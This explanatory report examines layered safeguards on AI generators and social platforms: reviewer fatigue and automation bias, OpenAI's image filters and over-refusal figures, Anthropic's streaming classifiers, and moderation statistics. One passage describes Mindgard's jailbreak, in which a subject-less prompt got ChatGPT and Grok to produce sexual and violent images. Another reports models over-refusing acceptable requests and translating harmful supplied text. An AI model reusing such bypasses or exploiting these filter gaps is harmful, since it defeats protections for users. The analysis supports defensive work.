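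In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, the criterion for reporting them rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Both professional searchers and novices showed the effect.

This affects the earlier example, in which an automatic check left only 60 harmful drafts for the editor, about 0.6% of the queue. The editor would miss 12 of them at 80% recall, but 26 at 56%. The early check is still worth having, since 40 harmful drafts escaped without it, but the reduction is only half of that calculated with the simple formula.

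The laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem. The effect was larger in experiments that gave people feedback after every picture, which constantly reminded them that targets were rare. Caruso and colleagues describe later tasks, including face matching and spotting road hazards, in which the effect appeared only with such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the reverse happened, and people widened their idea of the target as it became rarer. Editors seldom get immediate feedback on each draft. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which suggests that weak results may have gone unpublished. Most of the evidence comes from prevalences of 2% to 5%, and all of it comes from searching pictures, not from judging whether a paragraph is true.

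Detection also falls as the monitoring period lengthens, a decline that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes as well documented. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Shorter shifts should help if they are right, but if the raised criterion is the main cause, a rested editor will still object too rarely.

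### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An editor reviewing AI-written text can make both mistakes, since the draft is itself a suggestion and a second program may have marked it as safe.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the medical evidence, including an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, they were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the least experienced, 24.8% in the middle group and 45.5% among the most experienced. These figures don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence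 of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison and found that wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level. The paper also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify.

Telling reviewers to be careful may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which erroneous AI advice misled physicians who had been trained in how AI works. In Beck's experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but people who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it. The bonus was only 75 pence, so the result is weak evidence of what a newsroom could achieve by making accuracy count towards promotion.

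People do not always copy AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some specialists received a report from an AI chatbot before seeing a patient. The researchers could barely distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who had received no report. But the specialists could question the patient, and an editor with only the draft has no comparable source of independent judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

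### The dispute over required oversight

Many laws still rely on a human reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises the European Union's AI Act as requiring that people overseeing certain systems be able to watch for anomalies and override or disregard the output. Under the Act, they should also remain alert to automation bias, which training did not prevent in the physicians' trial.

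*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies and raises two objections. The first is that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and miss what the system leaves out. The second is that the policies therefore give agencies false reassurance about adopting faulty systems, and when a system does harm, the clerk who approved the decision gets blamed instead of the people who bought or built the system. Policies that require "meaningful" oversight have the same problems, because they still assume that people can provide it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and would give the public a say before adoption.

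Defenders of human review reply that these failures come from bad working conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier work to say that a reviewer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, a clear head and the motivation to do the job well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds usable evidence and time to assess it, and accepts that approval becomes largely a formality without them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, would judge oversight by whether it reduces harm. They share Green's worry about making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

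The two sides agree about the overworked reviewer but differ on whether organisations will pay for anything better once the machine produces thousands of items a day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of every decision the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and warns that it becomes rubber-stamping as volume grows. Green seems right that naming a reviewer proves nothing, but that is a reason to measure what reviewers catch, and several of the failures above come from conditions a publisher could change.

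The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove their posts. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), the lawyers Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that briefly reviewing every complaint would achieve little. They would have well-qualified staff study representative samples, find out what triggered each flag and use the findings to correct the system. They would keep individual review for serious decisions, such as closing an account. Sampling would help a publisher improve later articles, but it would not help a councillor misquoted in an article outside the sample.

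### Aids to reviewers

Most remedies for the effect of rarity have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that did, including making people wait before answering, splitting the picture into two halves and showing searchers which parts they had not yet looked at.

Planting known targets has worked better. Airports do this with software that projects an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the 250 real pictures. Adding 50 test pictures with feedback raised the share of real targets found, whether the tests came in one burst or at random intervals. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that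 bursts had increased them in an earlier experiment. The tests seem to work by making people believe targets are common. That would also explain why feedback on the real pictures, most of which contain no target, has the opposite effect.

Detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones. Planting invented quotations in the editor's queue might therefore help the editor find other invented quotations but do little for unlicensed photographs. It would at least let the site estimate the editor's recall, which is otherwise difficult to measure. The site would need a reliable way to remove the fakes before publication.

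Adding a second reader doubles the labour, and experiments have given mixed results on whether it reduces the effect of rarity. A Swedish trial that Sánchez describes assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading of their mammograms or reading supported by AI. With AI support, 6.4 cancers were found per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading work fell by 44%. Sensitivity was 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was the same. This is strong evidence that AI can help people find rare faults, but the AI in the trial had not made the mammograms, whereas a program checking AI-written articles may share the mistakes of the AI that wrote them.

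Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports reduces over-reliance. This is awkward with a finished article, because the draft is itself the machine's answer. The editor could still record a verdict before seeing the automatic checker's, or note the main points of the council minutes before opening the draft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests asking reviewers for written reasons both when they agree with the machine and when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

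Software could also highlight where a draft departs from its source. The closest evidence, on explanations of AI advice, is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A paragraph explaining why the article is trustworthy would probably do harm. Putting each quotation beside the matching line of the transcript makes checking quick, and a quotation with no match is hard to overlook because the space beside it is empty. Software could also check the transcript against the draft and mark the speeches that the draft leaves out.

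## Checks inside an AI generator, from training to output

An AI-written draft that reaches an editor has already passed several checks that the generator's developer built, from filters on the training data to a classifier on the finished output. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, describes this kind of layering under the heading "defense in depth".

The layers work from different information. A filter on training data runs before any user has made a request, while a filter on finished images can examine exactly what the user is about to receive. OpenAI publishes safety documents called system cards with its new models, and one of them helps in comparing layers because it records how two layers judged the same images.

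### Filtering the training data

In the earliest check, the developer filters the text and pictures it has gathered for training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes filters that reduce personal information in the training data and classifiers that help keep out harmful material, such as sexual content involving a minor.

A model that has learned from few examples of a kind of picture will usually be worse at making one, however the user words the request. This limit holds even if every later filter fails. But filters on training data also miss things. If a developer collects a billion pictures, one in a thousand of them gory, and a classifier catches 95% of the gory ones, the model still learns from 50,000 gory pictures.

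A model can combine harmless things it has learned into something harmful. If it has learned what a particular councillor and a prison cell look like, it can generate a picture of the councillor in the cell. A data filter also can't do much about invented quotations, because they use the same words as real ones.

The main drawback is lost knowledge. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would also discard about 10 million acceptable pictures, perhaps including surgical photographs and war reporting. The developer may not notice the gap until a medical publisher asks for a picture of a wound, and filling it would require more training. OpenAI gives no figures for what its filters remove or how the model would behave without them, so this layer's contribution is hard to judge.

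### Training the model to refuse or redirect

Developers also train models to respond to harmful requests by complying, refusing or offering something safer, depending on the request and the conversation so far. This check can use context that a simple filter lacks. However, training only makes the intended response more likely, and an unusual request may get a different response from the ones the developer tested.

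A system that refuses harmful requests can also refuse acceptable ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers an image generator released in March 2025, which users reached through a chat model. The chat model could refuse to start the image generator. If it went ahead, one filter could block the prompt and another could block the finished image. OpenAI measured safety and over-refusal (blocking or refusing acceptable requests), first with the filters alone and then with the chat model's refusals added.

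| Test prompts | Safety score, filters only | Safety score, with chat refusals | Score for avoiding over-refusal, filters only | Score for avoiding over-refusal, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers trying to break the system | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| From automated testing | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Based on realistic use | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

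On the automated prompts, chat refusals reduced unsafe results from 31 to 25 per 1,000 but raised wrongful refusals from 101 to 170 per 1,000. That trade-off would be a bad one for a site that mostly illustrates council news, but perhaps a good one for a service where a single unsafe result could do serious damage.

With the realistic prompts, wrongful refusals rose only from 4 to 7 per 1,000, while unsafe results fell from 71 to 68. The testers' prompts probably included many acceptable requests that resembled forbidden ones, which would explain why wrongful refusals were a much bigger problem there. A developer who tested only with prompts like the testers' would overestimate how much wrongful refusals would annoy ordinary users. The realistic prompts still came from OpenAI's safety categories, so the 71 per 1,000 is not the share of everyday images that were unsafe.

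A newer kind of training steers the model towards a safe answer, which OpenAI calls a safe completion, instead of a refusal. If a user asks for a picture of the councillor being beaten up outside the pool, the model might draw an angry but peaceful protest. The user still gets something usable, which helps a reporter who phrased an innocent request badly. But it may not be what the user asked for, and an editor in a hurry might not notice that the model has changed the scene. OpenAI also uses the approach for text, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on safe completions in general and for users under 18.

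### Screening the request

A request filter examines the user's words and any uploaded pictures, then either passes them to the generator or blocks them. Blocking a request at this point saves computation and prevents the harmful item from being created.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes two checks before an image is generated. Classifiers first assess the request. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, then checks all the text and pictures that the generator is about to use. For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined analysis of the uploaded picture and the instruction. A portrait of a councillor and an instruction to put a man in handcuffs are each harmless alone, but together they could produce a damaging fake.

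Request filters can also check records whose contents can't be inferred from the finished picture. The 2025 image generator compared every upload with a database of known child abuse images and let public figures opt out of being depicted. The news site could similarly check requests against a list of people who have not agreed to a generated portrait. This is one of the few ways to check for consent automatically, but it works only if the request identifies the person and the list is up to date.

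A developer has to decide which kind of mistake it prefers its classifier to make. When OpenAI launched its 2025 image generator, it did not allow users to edit photorealistic pictures of children, so it needed a classifier to tell children from adults. It set the classifier to count borderline cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic children but only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults, and one in five of the images it labelled as photorealistic children was something else. Treating some young-looking adults as children seems a reasonable way to protect children here, but erring so far towards caution would be strange in a filter for a harmless subject.

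Even a low false alarm rate affects many people when a generator is widely used. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make 4 billion images a week with the company's products. One wrongly blocked request for every thousand images would mean 4 million wrongful blocks a week.

The main weakness of request screening is that it has to predict the result. The generator adds thousands of details that the user never mentioned, any of which could be harmful.

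### Checking text as it appears

A chatbot usually shows its answer word by word as the model produces it, so a filter that waits for the complete answer runs after the user has read most of it.

Suppose the news site offers readers a chatbot that writes 20 words a second, and it gives a 600-word answer with a dangerous instruction at word 200. The instruction appears on the reader's screen after 10 seconds, but a final filter can't act until the answer is finished at 30 seconds. The site can then delete the answer, but this only corrects something the reader has already been shown and may have copied.

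The site could hold back every answer until the filter has finished, but readers would wait half a minute to see anything. A streaming classifier instead labels the unfinished text repeatedly and stops the answer when the risk passes a set threshold. If the site also delays the display by two seconds, the classifier has time to stop a bad sentence before anyone reads it. The pool article doesn't need a streaming classifier or a delay, because the site publishes it all at once.

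Judging unfinished text is harder than judging the whole. A history lesson may quote a racist speech before explaining what was wrong with it, and the first half of the lesson looks much like the speech. Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping an acceptable answer, and the classifier runs 30 times, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

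1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

This assumes the errors are independent. Consecutive checks examine almost the same text, so the true figure should be lower. Even so, a streaming classifier needs a stricter standard for raising an alarm than a filter that runs once.

Anthropic announced a system of this kind, called Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025. Its researchers listed allowed and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained one classifier on requests and another on outputs. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. In a test with 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, 86% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed 23.7% more computing power. These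 figures cover both classifiers together, so they don't measure how much the output classifier caught that the request classifier would have missed.

### Classifying the finished output

A final check is easier with images because a service can withhold an image until the check is complete. OpenAI's system passes each finished image to the same reasoning model that checked the inputs, and shows the user only the images that model allows. This check examines the image itself, whereas a request filter has to predict what the generator will make.

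Late-stage review wastes the work that went into any image it blocks. That matters less as generation gets faster. OpenAI says one version of Images 2.6 can produce a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds.

Some images require specialist knowledge to judge. For the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI tried to get the generator to make images, such as infographics, that could help a beginner produce dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert found a limited number accurate enough that they might help, a danger an ordinary reviewer would probably miss. OpenAI responded with a biological safety policy written for images, which it applies to all inputs and outputs.

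An output classifier, like a human editor who has only the finished item, can detect a wound in a picture but can't determine whether the councillor was ever at the pool.

### How two layers combined in Images 2.0

To test its layers together, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that broke its rules. It let the generator make the images, used an automated grader to identify the ones that broke the rules, and then worked out which of those each layer would have caught. The grader's decisions were based on the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI ran the test in instant mode, the standard mode, and in thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before making an image. Thinking mode produced so few rule-breaking images on the first run that OpenAI repeated the prompts to get a larger sample.

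The last two rows of the table follow from OpenAI's counts.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both layers | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
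| Expected to escape if misses were independent | 20 | 56 |
| Escapes as a share of all images generated | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In instant mode, both layers caught 469 of the 685 violating images. The prompt layer alone caught another 60, and the image layer alone caught 129. The number that got through would have risen from 27 to 87 without the prompt layer, and to 156 without the image layer. On these figures, the later image layer would be the better choice if OpenAI could keep only one, but removing either would have let through many more violating images.

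The two layers' misses were also only weakly correlated. The image layer missed 12.7% of the violating images and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If these misses were independent, about 20 images would have escaped both layers, but 27 did. The correlation is about 0.08, or about 0.02 in thinking mode, compared with 0.3 in Han's example of repeated checks.

This is encouraging evidence for Han's advice to make checks different. The first layer judges the request and the second judges the resulting picture, so the second may catch an obviously violent picture produced by a vaguely worded request that got past the first.

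The recall figures may be too high, though, because OpenAI could count an image as violating only if its automated grader flagged it. If the grader and the image layer miss the same kinds of violations, the images that both missed are not among the 685. Having people check a sample would help show whether this happened.

The results also don't include a false alarm rate. OpenAI counted an outcome as safe if the image was acceptable or a filter caught it. By that measure, 99.1% of instant-mode outcomes were safe, but a system that blocked every request would score 100%. The 2025 test of chat refusals was more informative because it also measured what users lost.

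### Why fewer bad images did not mean fewer escapes

Thinking mode reduced violating images from 22.0% to 6.7%, which OpenAI attributes to training that teaches the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. The proportion of all images that were violating and got past the filters barely changed, at 0.84%, because the filters caught a smaller share of the violating images that remained. If they had caught the same share as before, the proportion would have fallen to about 0.26%.

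Instant mode produced 685 violating images, and thinking mode would have produced about 208 in the same number of images. The filters would have caught about 182 of those 208, leaving 26 escapes, compared with 27 in instant mode. Thinking mode would therefore have prevented about 477 violating images but reduced escapes by only one. With so few escapes, chance could easily be hiding a real difference of several images in either direction.

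The likely reason is selection. A request that openly demands gore is easy for the thinking model to recognise and redirect, and for the prompt layer to block. Once the model has redirected most of those requests, a larger share of what reaches the filters is hard to catch, just as the news site's editor received harder cases after an early check removed the obvious faults. The prompt layer's recall also fell further than the image layer's, as one would expect if the openly worded requests had gone.

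But OpenAI did not design the comparison to test this explanation, and the two modes differ in more than their safety training. Thinking mode can expand a short prompt into a detailed scene and add material from the web, so harmful details may enter after the user has written an apparently harmless request. That would reduce the prompt layer's recall even without any selection. Repeating the prompts may also have let a few stubborn ones contribute several images each.

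A better test would use only prompts that produced violating images in both modes. If the filters did equally well in both modes on those prompts, selection would explain the drop. If they did worse in thinking mode, the cause would be something about the images or how the system made them.

Safer generation may still be worth having even when it barely reduces the number of harmful images that get past the filters. More people get a usable picture, and the service wastes less work on images it then blocks. Safer generation also limits the harm if someone finds a way around both filters. In this test, about 7% of images would then be harmful in thinking mode, compared with 22% in instant mode.

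### Images 2.5 and the differences between harms

OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on one set of adversarial prompts. Sunburst produced safe images for 77.0% of the prompts and Flare for 79.4%, both statistically significant increases from 75.2% for Images 2.0. Sunburst showed the user an unsafe image for 1.09% of the prompts and Flare for 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, but OpenAI found that neither reduction was statistically significant.

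The 1.64% for Images 2.0 is nearly twice the rate in that model's own card. OpenAI probably changed the prompts or the grading between the two tests, so figures from different cards are not reliable evidence of a trend.

The results varied by category. Prompts about wrongdoing, violent or not, led to an unsafe image on the user's screen more than five times as often as prompts aimed at sexual images, even though Sunburst produced a safe image for far more of them. For the sexual prompts, the model produced a safe image 10.4% of the time, the filters blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% led to an unsafe image reaching the user. For the wrongdoing prompts, those figures were 86.9%, 10.2% and 2.86%.

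Of the prompts that did not produce a safe image, the filters stopped about 99% in the sexual category but only 78% in the wrongdoing category. A classifier can detect nudity in the image itself, but a forged parking permit looks like a real one, and its harm depends on what someone does with it. Reporting only an average across all categories would hide this difference.

Some categories are too small to support strong conclusions. For extremism, the share of prompts that led to an unsafe image fell from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with both new models. All the percentages in that category are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, in which case the entire improvement is one image.

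### Harmful pictures from innocuous requests

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had got ChatGPT to make sexualised images and scenes of graphic violence with a simple prompt. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, Mindgard had slightly altered a widely shared prompt that people used for funny results. The prompt did not name a subject, so the sexual and violent content came from the generator.

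The next month, Mindgard told Axios that the prompt also worked on Grok, a rival chatbot. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes pictures of nude women and bloody body parts, made from a prompt that contained no explicit request for them. Grok refused when Axios tried the prompt.

These attempts by security researchers show the limits of request screening, since a filter that looks for forbidden subjects can't detect one in a request that names no subject. Because the attempts were deliberate and neither report gives a success rate, they don't show that ordinary users often get gore by accident. OpenAI told the BBC that it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. Those safeguards may stop similarly worded prompts, but the next one may be worded quite differently.

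Only a check on the image can reliably deal with this problem, and the images Mindgard obtained must have passed that check too. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in instant mode, the prompt layer passed the requests behind 156 violating images, and the image layer caught 129 of those images (83%). In thinking mode, the prompt layer passed the requests behind 242 violating images, more than half of the total, and the image layer caught 76% of them. A service that screened only requests would have shown users all of these images.

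A publisher can reduce the risk by making requests more specific. The news site's system could always state the subject, setting and people in a picture, and its output check could compare the image with that description. An image with a wound that nobody requested would fail, even if the site's general rules allowed wounds in some articles.

### Harmful material inside a harmless task

A harmless request can also come with harmful material. Suppose the news site asks its AI system to summarise letters from residents about the pool, and one letter calls for violence against an ethnic group. A filter that checks only the instruction to summarise would not detect the call for violence.

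In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,357 harmful texts and asked language models to perform nine ordinary tasks on each, such as translating, polishing or summarising. An automated classifier labelled the results. GPT-5.2 produced harmful text in 35.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 38.9%. The older GPT-4 Turbo did so in 21.7%, so newer models were not always safer. The lowest rate was 4.3%, for a small Llama 3 model.

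Across the nine models, translating the supplied text produced harmful output 51.2% of the time, compared with 7.1% for writing posts on the same topic. Models seem to filter harmful content less when they pass on someone else's words than when they draw on what they learned in training. Chu and colleagues suggest that safety training may not cover this situation. They read 500 examples from a large public safety-training dataset and found none that resembled a translation task.

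Not all of these results are clearly failures. Chu and colleagues compare the models with professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to refuse material that could harm the public. But a court interpreter has to translate a threat, as does a newspaper reporting on one. If the councillor receives threats in another language, the site's reporter needs an accurate translation. A model that refused to provide one would be over-refusing, although printing the threat in full might still be wrong.

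The researchers also tested whether models fail to recognise harmful material or just don't check for it. They asked six older models to translate 94 hateful texts, sometimes with an instruction to carry out a safety check first. Without the instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a harmful translation every time. With it, the rate fell to 27.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 5% for the other five models. Models nearly always declined to translate texts they had labelled as harmful, and each model's actions matched its labels at least 93.5% of the time.

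So these models could recognise the material but often did not use that ability until told to. The remedy takes only one added instruction and a little more computing. However, the experiment covered only one kind of harm and one task, and it did not include GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. It also used only harmful texts, so it did not measure how many harmless ones the instruction would lead the models to reject.

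The site could set its system to check each of the residents' letters before summarising any, and to pass doubtful ones to an editor instead of refusing the whole task. The editor would then read the original violent letter. If the system checked only after summarising, the summary might already have reduced that letter to a bland sentence about "strong feelings on both sides".

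## Content moderation before, at and after publication

Unlike a news site, which chooses what it publishes, a large social media platform publishes what users upload unless a check stops it, and most posts become public before anyone at the company has seen them. Some checks run before publication. Others run once people are already seeing the post, when they can only limit the damage.

### One post and its audience

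Suppose someone uses an AI generator to make a video of the pool councillor accepting an envelope of cash, and uploads it to a video platform. While the user types a caption, the platform may show a prompt asking whether they really want to post it. When the file arrives, software computes its hash, a short code derived from the contents, and compares it with the hashes of material the platform has banned. Hash matching is fast and rarely makes mistakes, but it only finds copies of banned material, so it would miss the councillor video, which is new.

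A classifier then scores the pictures, sound and caption. The platform blocks the video if the score is very high and sends it to a human reviewer if the score is borderline. If the platform holds a borderline video back until the reviewer decides, the reviewer is doing late-stage review. If it publishes the video before the review, the reviewer can only correct a mistake. The job looks the same on the reviewer's screen in both cases, and the reviewer is as prone to fatigue and to missing rare targets as the news site's editor.

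Once the video is public, the platform can label it or stop recommending it. Viewers can report it, a reviewer can remove it, and the person who uploaded it can appeal. An appeal can correct the removal of an acceptable post, but it may succeed too late to matter, as when the platform restores a genuine recording of the council debate a week after the vote.

The table assumes that the fake video would get 50,000 views in a week if the platform did nothing.

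| When the platform removes the video | Views by then | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|
| At upload, after an automatic check | 0 | 50,000 |
| After 1 hour, when a reviewer reaches it | 2,000 | 48,000 |
| After 6 hours, following user reports | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| After 23 hours, following a complaint from the councillor | 40,000 | 10,000 |

Limiting distribution is useful when the platform isn't sure whether the video is genuine. Suppose it stops recommending the video after an hour, and nine in ten of the later views would have come from recommendations. Total views fall from 50,000 to 6,800, and the platform can start recommending the video again if it turns out to be genuine.

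Removing a video doesn't affect copies that viewers have already saved or sent to friends. But it can protect other people, because the platform can add the video's hash to its blocklist and reject new copies at upload.

### What TikTok's removal figures leave out

TikTok removed 184.0 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of everything users uploaded, according to IT-Online. Automated systems detected and took down 178.0 million of them, and TikTok later reinstated 8.8 million. Globally, TikTok removed 99.3% of the videos before any user reported them and 94.4% within 24 hours, according to ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos*.

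These percentages leave out the harmful videos that TikTok didn't find, so they don't measure recall. Assuming that the 175.2 million videos it removed and didn't reinstate were all removed correctly, the same published figures would fit a recall of about 90% if TikTok missed 20 million harmful videos, or about 50% if it missed 175 million.

The 99.3% figure is especially easy to misread. A platform that had 1,000 harmful videos and removed only 100 of them, 99 before anyone reported them, could advertise a rate of 99% even though its recall was 10%. The rate would also rise if users stopped reporting videos. Viewers are unlikely to report the councillor video if they believe it, so a convincing fake may never be counted in the statistics.

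A video removed at upload and one removed after 23 hours count as equal successes in the 24-hour figure, although in the example the second had 40,000 views. The figure can also fall because a platform finds old videos that it had previously missed. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that TikTok removed 188.3 million videos in the second quarter, 99.5% of them before a user report but only 92.7% within 24 hours. About 13.7 million of the removed videos had been up for more than a day, compared with about 10.3 million in the first quarter. TikTok may have found more old videos, or it may have become slower.

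Reinstatements give some idea of wrongful removals. The 8.8 million reinstated videos equal 4.8% of the quarter's removals. The true error rate could be higher, since some people whose videos TikTok wrongly removed will not have appealed. In the second quarter, reinstatements fell to 6.3 million, which could mean fewer mistakes or fewer successful appeals.

### Sampling what people actually see

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) explains that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates how much violating content gets past its checks by labelling samples of content. Meta's "prevalence" is the share of views that go to violating content, so one violating post that a million people see raises it more than a thousand posts that nobody sees do. This makes it closer to an escape rate than to the prevalence a reviewer would measure in a queue.

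Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025, down from 0.19–0.20%. Meta attributes the fall to adjustments in its detection technology. At the new rate, someone who looked at 200 posts a day would see a violating one about every three days.

Prevalence is more informative about exposure than any of TikTok's figures, but it doesn't measure recall either. A rate of 0.15% could result from a good classifier screening many violent posts or a poor one screening very few. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also gives a "proactive rate", the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before people reported it. That rate has the same limitation as TikTok's 99.3%.

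The estimate also depends on how reviewers label the sample. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to changes in its reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labelled the samples, so the amount of such content that users saw may not have increased.

Meta plans to use AI to help measure the prevalence of posts that break its rules, while also using more advanced AI to enforce those rules. If both systems miss the same kinds of posts, those posts will stay up and the estimate will leave them out. OpenAI's test of its image filters had the same weakness.

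Meta publishes two figures on wrongful enforcement. It says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. For scale, 0.1% of 200 billion items is 200 million. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of the year. If Meta uses "precision" in its ordinary sense, about one in eleven of its enforcement actions on Facebook was a mistake. Both figures can be true because the first compares mistakes with all posts and the second with only the posts Meta acted on.

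Comparing AI systems with human reviewers doesn't show how much harmful content gets through. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and reduced mistakes by over 60%. If people caught 10% of the solicitation, an AI that caught twice as much would still miss 80%.

### Prompts that ask people to reconsider

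A platform can measure the effect of a check directly by applying it to some users and not others. Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico did this on Twitter (now X) in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022). When software classified a draft as likely to be offensive, users in the treatment group saw a message inviting them to reconsider, while the control group could post as usual.

Users who got the prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. They cancelled about 9% of the prompted tweets, revised about 22% and sent the rest unchanged. The overall reduction was much smaller than the combined share of cancelled and revised tweets, partly because a revised tweet can still be offensive. People who had seen a prompt also wrote fewer offensive tweets later, and their prompted tweets drew fewer offensive replies. The experiment can't show whether people would start ignoring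 the prompts after seeing them for a year.

Another experiment tried to make people think about accuracy. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two American sites that fact-checkers rated as untrustworthy. The message asked them to judge the accuracy of a single headline. Over the next 24 hours, the users shared news from somewhat more reliable sources on average. That is a short period, and the researchers chose when to send the message rather than sending it when the user was about to post.

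In 2021, TikTok tested a prompt on videos that fact-checkers could not verify. The company labelled these videos and asked viewers who tried to share one whether they were sure. TikTok reported a 24% fall in sharing. Such a prompt limits the spread of a video that is already public, so it could help with the councillor video even though its maker would ignore any warning.

These effects are modest. A 6% reduction would leave 188 of 200 harmful posts for later checks. But a user who is prompted by mistake can dismiss the message and post anyway, so a platform can show prompts in borderline cases where removing the post would be unreasonable. Prompts work on people who are angry or careless, but are unlikely to stop someone who has put hours of effort into a fake video of a councillor.

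### Livestreams

A livestream has no draft to trigger a prompt and no uploaded file for a classifier to check, because viewers see each moment as it happens. A complete recording is available for approval only after the live audience has watched it.

A platform can check the title and the account's record before a live broadcast begins, and run a classifier on the picture and sound during it. As with a chatbot's answer, a short delay gives the platform time to stop something harmful before anyone sees it. But with a 30-second delay, a presenter's answers to viewers' questions would all reach them half a minute late.

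ITWeb reports that TikTok interrupted more than 188,000 live broadcasts in South Africa for breaking its rules in the last quarter of 2025. The figure would be more informative if TikTok also said how long the violations had lasted and how many people were watching.

In March 2019, a gunman livestreamed part of his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook said fewer than 200 people watched live, and that the first user report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. Over the next 24 hours, the company removed 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Hash matching and other automatic checks helped once Facebook had a recording to compare uploads with, but up to 300,000 copies still got past the upload stage.

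### Reviewing posts or reviewing the system

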